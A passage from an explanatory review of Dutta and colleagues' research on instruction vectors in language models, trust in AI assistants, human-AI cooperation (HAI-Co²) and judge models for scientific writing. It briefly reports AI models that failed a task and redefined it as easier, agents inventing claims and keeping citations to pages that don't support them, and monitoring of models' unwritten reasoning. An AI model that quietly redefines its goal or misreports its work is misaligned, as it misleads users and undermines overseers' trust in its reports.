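The animal comes after the full stop, so the saved vector can't contain information about it. If the answer rises, the vector must contain information about the instruction. The largest improvements came from a few layers, and the authors call the representations in those layers instruction vectors.

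Two layers patched together often did more than the separate effects of each would suggest. The authors call this superadditivity and write it as

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* are the vectors from two layers and *f* is the effect of patching them. They measured the effect mainly by reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top-ranked token, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth.

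In the smaller base model, patching layers 4 and 8 together on the flying task raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17. Neither layer alone was among the ten best single layers and pairs, the weakest of which scored 0.05, so their separate effects add up to about 0.1 at most. But on antonyms, after training on example responses, layer 3 alone scored 0.14, and adding layer 14 left the score unchanged.

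The authors report that a significance test confirms the inequality for all models and tasks, but their published figures point to an error in the test. Each sample scores 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't, so the average should be compared with 0.5. The published statistics instead match a comparison with 50, which no average of ones and zeros could reach. Those statistics imply that the inequality held in 57 of 100 samples for layers 4 and 8, which could be chance, and in 88 of 100 for layers 5 and 8, which is much more convincing.

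Reciprocal rank can also make additive effects look superadditive. Two patches might each lift the answer from 100th place to tenth, a gain of 0.09, but together lift it to first, a gain of 0.99. Each patch may simply have added the same amount to the answer's underlying score. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also measured those scores and report the same pattern. But for the base model on the flying task, the pair of layers 4 and 8 isn't among the ten best by score, and even those ten pairs lowered the answer's score slightly. The researchers prefer ranks because a patch can raise the scores of all tokens at once.

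### Following the paths through a model

If layers work in combination, patching them one by one may give a misleading picture of how the model uses an instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore developed a method that changes nothing inside the model. It relies on the fact that a non-linear network can behave like a linear one for a single input. In a simple feed-forward network, each unit is either on or off for a given input *x*. Once that pattern is fixed, the network's output is

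$$W_2 D W_1 x$$

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the network's weight matrices and *D* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The authors treat the model's normalisation steps in a similar way and take the attention weights as they are. The whole computation then becomes a sum of paths, each leading from an input token to the output through a particular series of heads and layers.

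There were too many paths to examine all of them, so they followed only the strongest attention links and kept the paths that placed the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. More of these paths usually started at the instruction's last token than at any other. The flying task was an exception, though it still fits the general idea. The first sentence of its instruction states the task, and the second only asks for "yes" or "no". The most paths started at the full stop after the first sentence.

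They then compared the heads along these paths. Different instructions activated nearly the same heads in the earliest layers but different heads in later layers. From this, they conclude that a shared early circuit builds the instruction vector, which then selects the circuit that handles the query, so they call instruction vectors "circuit selectors". They also conclude that base models form these vectors but need instruction training before the vectors can select circuits.

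The evidence for selection is indirect. Different instructions are associated with different later paths, but the researchers didn't swap one vector for another and check whether the path changed. Their method also takes the attention weights and the pattern of active units as given, although any selection would have to work through these. The path analysis covered only the 1-billion-parameter models. The patching results are also somewhat at odds with the supposed need for instruction training. On the flying task, the best gain from patching one or two layers was 0.17 in the small base model and only 0.05 after training on example responses.

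### Can single components take the credit?

Much of mechanistic interpretability assigns a function to each component of a model. For example, a head might move names, or a layer might recall facts. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that this approach can underestimate components that work together. If a component has an effect only when another is active, it will look unimportant when tested alone.

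Their argument would also apply to Dutta's 2024 study of chain-of-thought reasoning, though this is an inference, not their claim. That study scored heads for decisions by restoring them one at a time, so a head that works only in combination with another would have scored poorly. The study later tested the selected heads in groups of several hundred, so its evidence that those groups were sufficient is stronger than its evidence that it ranked individual heads correctly.

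A defender of circuit tracing, which maps the connections between components that produce a behaviour, could accept all this and keep the method. Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that the usual graphs can't represent two variables that jointly determine a third. But a graph can have two arrows leading to a component that responds only when both inputs are present. The problem would then be that researchers score each arrow separately, which they could fix by testing combinations. That would take a lot of computation, because the 1,024 heads of Llama-2 7B already form more than half a million pairs.

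The findings also challenge the linear representation hypothesis less than they might seem to. This hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal space, so a simple linear classifier can detect them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained such a classifier on 200 rewordings of each instruction, and it identified the task with more than 98 percent accuracy. But a model can store information linearly and still use it non-linearly, and their results count against the further assumption that these representations' effects simply add up.

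Another Darmstadt paper supports the linear view of storage. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested whether a linear classifier could use a model's internal vectors to predict, before the model answered, whether it would recall a fact about a footballer, film, city or song. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the classifier was right 82 percent of the time, against a baseline of 51 percent. Accuracy fell only to 79 percent when an unrelated sentence came before the prompt, but to 65 percent when other facts about the same subject did. The smallest model they tested, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, showed no signal. "Self-awareness" is a strong term for this, since the authors don't know which components produce the signal or use it. Their definition of a known fact is also loose, because the tokens of the right answer only had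 to be among the model's top 500 predictions, and models hardly ever output tokens ranked near the bottom of that list.

The two largest industrial teams in the field have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms by breaking it into components, but now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for reasoning that it doesn't write out. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These shifts make the dispute over how layers interact matter less in practice, because a monitor can be useful without a complete account of the model, but they don't show that Bigoulaeva and colleagues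 are right.

Linear methods are still useful in this work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a tool that uses one linear map per layer to read concepts from a model's internal vectors. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Such a tool requires that concepts can be read linearly, but not that the effects of different layers are additive.

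## What does he say about trusting AI assistants and working with them?

Dutta and his co-authors argue that a chatbot shouldn't be anyone's only source of scientific knowledge, and that AI should complement experts rather than imitate them. Later evidence mostly supports the first view, but the case for the second relies partly on a claim about AI's limits that quickly became outdated.

### Why popular errors come back

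In December 2023 Dutta and Chakraborty published a short essay, *Thus Spake ChatGPT*, in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine. Their main argument is that a language model learns from the majority of its training text, and rigorous science is a small minority of what people write about science. The model's answers therefore repeat the simplifications and mistakes of popular accounts, in confident prose that even experts may not question.

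One of their examples is the definition of a fractal. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot defined it as a shape whose Hausdorff dimension, a measure of how densely it fills space, exceeds its topological dimension, which is 1 for an ordinary curve. Popular writing tends to describe fractals as shapes that look the same at every scale. That description also fits a straight line, which isn't a fractal by Mandelbrot's definition because both its dimensions are 1. ChatGPT began with the popular version and moved towards Mandelbrot's only after further questions.

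So the model had learned the rigorous definition, but a reader who didn't know to ask again would have missed it.

In another example, ChatGPT made no factual error but presented the majority opinion as if it were the only one. When answering a question about quantum measurement, it assumed the Copenhagen interpretation, in which measuring a particle collapses its state. It didn't mention the many-worlds interpretation, which makes the same predictions but holds that each outcome happens in its own branch of reality.

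Dutta and Chakraborty concede that they cherry-picked their examples. They also couldn't confirm the cause, because OpenAI hadn't released the training data. They were more concerned about ChatGPT's design, because it couldn't cite its sources at the time, which left users to accept whichever version it gave them. They point out that people have seldom relied on a single teacher for all their knowledge, and they ask whether a human-like AI is the best aid to humans. They saw some promise in Microsoft's Bing chat, which showed ordinary search results along with the assistant's answer.

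### A test with science questions

A larger test followed the essay. *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), which Dutta and Chakraborty co-wrote, gave 16 models a new set of 742 yes/no questions about difficult science, called SCiPS-QA. Of these questions, 510 have known answers. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, wrote those 510 from Wikipedia summaries, and the researchers checked them by hand. The other 232 are open problems, mostly in mathematics and physics, for which the correct response is that nobody knows.

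| Model | All questions (% correct) | Known answers | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 69.3 | 74.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, tuned to follow instructions | 62.8 | 78.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.6 | 75.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.6 | 69.1 | 34.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.2 | 49.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama-2-70B, tuned for chat | 42.3 | 61.6 | 0.0 |

The tuned versions of the two large Llama models did better than the originals on questions with known answers but much worse at recognising open problems. But the original Llama-2-70B's high score on open problems was unstable, falling to 23.2 percent when the researchers took the most common of ten sampled answers to each question.

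These scores are for models that are now long out of date, and one of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had helped write the test. The answer key is also wrong for any open problem solved since 2024. The test shows how often models were wrong, but not whether they were repeating popular misconceptions, as the essay had argued.

The finding about human readers may last longer. The researchers chose 30 of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations in each of four subjects and recruited two people per subject, all with at least a graduate degree in it, to rate how convincing they were from 1 to 5. Correct explanations scored higher overall, but many wrong ones scored above 3. It is unclear how many, because Bajpai and colleagues write of a "considerable fraction" in their results and a "significant majority" in their conclusion. They also write in the introduction that seeing the model's final answer made people easier to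 mislead, but in their results people judged the explanations better when they could see the answer. The study shows that wrong explanations can persuade educated readers, but eight raters are too few to establish how often.

Using another model to check the answers didn't help. GPT-4 Turbo gave more of its own wrong explanations a perfect score for factual accuracy than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

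### Assistants that cite their sources

The 2023 essay criticized ChatGPT for being unable to search the web and attach links to its answers, which many assistants now do. But in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and research agents and found that between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses these systems cited had probably never existed. The problem looks fixable, since the share of dead links fell below 1 percent when the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links.

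It's harder to make sure that the linked page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

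These figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. The researchers' software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been meant to cover. A language model then judged the results and counted uncertain cases as failures. The tested models are also older than today's leading ones.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of research systems made up of several agents, shows how invented claims can end up in a report with citations. In one case, a search agent invented a commitment in a space programme and a second agent copied it into its notes. The final report then presented it with links to real articles that didn't mention it. In another, the agent writing the report turned an invented software procedure into a vaguer claim and kept the citations. Readers can open the linked pages and check, which they couldn't do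 with ChatGPT's answers in 2023, but a link is weak evidence that a claim is true.

### Solving problems together

Dutta answers the essay's question about human-like AI most fully in *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with nine co-authors that *Computational Linguistics* published in December 2025. He and his co-authors propose a framework called HAI-Co², short for human-AI co-construction. They argue that AI is a poor partner on complex work because it loses track of large solutions, gives people few ways to express what they want, and doesn't adapt as their preferences change. In their programming example, GPT-4 Turbo didn't provide complete code when asked and broke one feature while repairing another. When the user edited the code directly, the model treated the edits as ordinary text and didn't learn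 the preferences behind them.

HAI-Co² treats problem solving as a joint search through candidate solutions. The candidates exist at several levels, from the most abstract, $\mathcal{X}_0$, to the most concrete, $\mathcal{X}_J$. A function $f_j$ turns a candidate at level *j* into its more abstract version at level *j* − 1. Going the other way, an abstract candidate *x*′ has a whole set of possible refinements:

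$$f_j^{(-1)}(x') = \{x \in \mathcal{X}_j \mid f_j(x) = x'\}$$

A utility function $U^t(x)$ represents how good a candidate *x* is at time *t*. It depends on time because people often work out what they want while they work on the solution. Neither partner knows the function exactly, so the AI estimates it from the expert's choices, comments and edits. If the expert changes *x* into *x*′, for instance, the difference $U^t(x') - U^t(x)$ represents the preference behind the edit. The AI then looks for a candidate that scores well on the estimate, and uses the expert's reaction to improve the estimate for the next round.

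The paper's example is a Python program that simulates a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. The user gives a rough description, and the system writes two specifications in plain language. The user picks one and edits it, for example by removing some modules and adding others. The system records these preferences, revises the specification, and produces four diagrams of how the program's parts could fit together. It compares the diagrams in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and turns the two finalists into programs. The user runs both, chooses the better one and reports any errors, which starts another round. Because the parts are separate, the user can request a change to the display without the system rewriting the physics.

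Fourteen doctoral students compared records of sessions with this prototype and with plain GPT-4 Turbo. Twelve thought the prototype captured the user's initial preferences better, 11 thought it adapted better when preferences changed, and 12 thought it was more suitable for writing software. The authors acknowledge that this is only a demonstration. The students did not use the systems themselves, the sessions covered a single programming problem, and notes in the records pointed out the prototype's intermediate steps.

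Dutta and colleagues call the human expert and the AI "equal partners", meaning that their roles are complementary. The expert may understand the people who need the solution, while the AI can search more information and run tests faster. They suggest, however, that the user's preferences should prevail in a conflict. They see a risk of manipulation if the AI helps to set the goal, and cite a report of models that failed at a task and redefined it to be easier. Their proposed safeguards include a second AI that alerts the user to changes in the goal that the first didn't clearly communicate. These remarks appear in technical papers, and dblp's list of his publications up to February 2026 includes no title on AI risk or governance.

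### Are expert problems still unsolved?

The position paper assumes that complex problems in expert domains are "far from being solved", which is now hard to defend as a general statement. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning" that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

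Dutta and colleagues accept that AI may solve even complex problems alone if they are fully specified in a form a computer can check, as in chess and Go. A mathematical conjecture is fairly close to that, since the question is fixed and a proof is either valid or not. HAI-Co² is meant for problems whose goal is unclear at the start.

Even if AI can't solve such problems alone, a partnership with people won't necessarily do better. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that combining people and AI doesn't guarantee better performance. A stronger argument for their approach is that even a very capable system has to find out what a particular expert wants, and the expert may not know until there is a draft to react to. That is a good reason to consult the expert throughout, though it doesn't require an equal partnership.

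### Judging scientific writing

The position paper's second example was the related-work section of a research paper, which explains how the paper differs from earlier studies. Dutta worked on this problem with Furkan Şahinuç and Gurevych in Darmstadt. Their paper, *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (2025), presents GREP, a system that judges such sections and gives the writing model feedback for another draft. GREP separates requirements that every section must meet, such as accurate citations, from preferences that vary between authors, such as length and how much space each cited paper gets. For the preferences, it uses the section that the author published as a guide.

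GREP gives its judge models narrow questions, such as whether one sentence matches the paper it cites, along with examples of good and bad answers. To test it, 16 researchers compared drafts from pairs of models. On citation accuracy in language-processing papers, the best version of GREP matched the researchers' judgments 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 to 66 percent for three existing judge models. In computer vision, its lead over the best of the three was smaller, 72 percent to 67 percent.

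According to GREP, even the best writing model, OpenAI's o3-mini, cited every source accurately in only 20 percent of its first drafts, and feedback made it worse. Errors by the model that GREP uses to check citations could explain much of that figure, since it was right in only 82 percent of 50 cases in a preliminary test. The papers in the study cite 13 or 14 others on average. If the checker wrongly rejected one accurate citation in ten, independently of the others, a flawless draft with 13 citations would pass only about a quarter of the time.

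In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026), Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych trained a smaller judge model, with 7 billion parameters, that reads the evaluation criteria in its prompt, so it can apply different standards to different tasks. They used reinforcement learning in two stages. The first mainly rewards a correct score. In the second, the model sees its earlier reasoning without the score, rereads the criteria and decides again. It earns 1 point for correcting a wrong score and 0.5 for keeping a right one, and loses 0.5 for staying wrong and 1 for changing a right score to a wrong one.

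The resulting model, SciRM-Ref, averaged 76 percent accuracy across four tasks, compared with 75 for o3-mini, 74 for GPT-5.2 and 67 for the model it was built from. Its advantage came from the tasks it had trained on, especially judging how useful peer reviews are. On two new tasks, it did no better than GPT-5.2 and worse than o3-mini.

The result on one of those tasks also casts doubt on the benefit of the second stage. The extra training raised the model's accuracy at judging whether two summaries agreed about a paper's novelty from 61 to 74 percent, which Şahinuç and colleagues interpret as better reasoning. But 56 of the 76 pairs did agree, so a judge that always answered "yes" would also have scored 74 percent.
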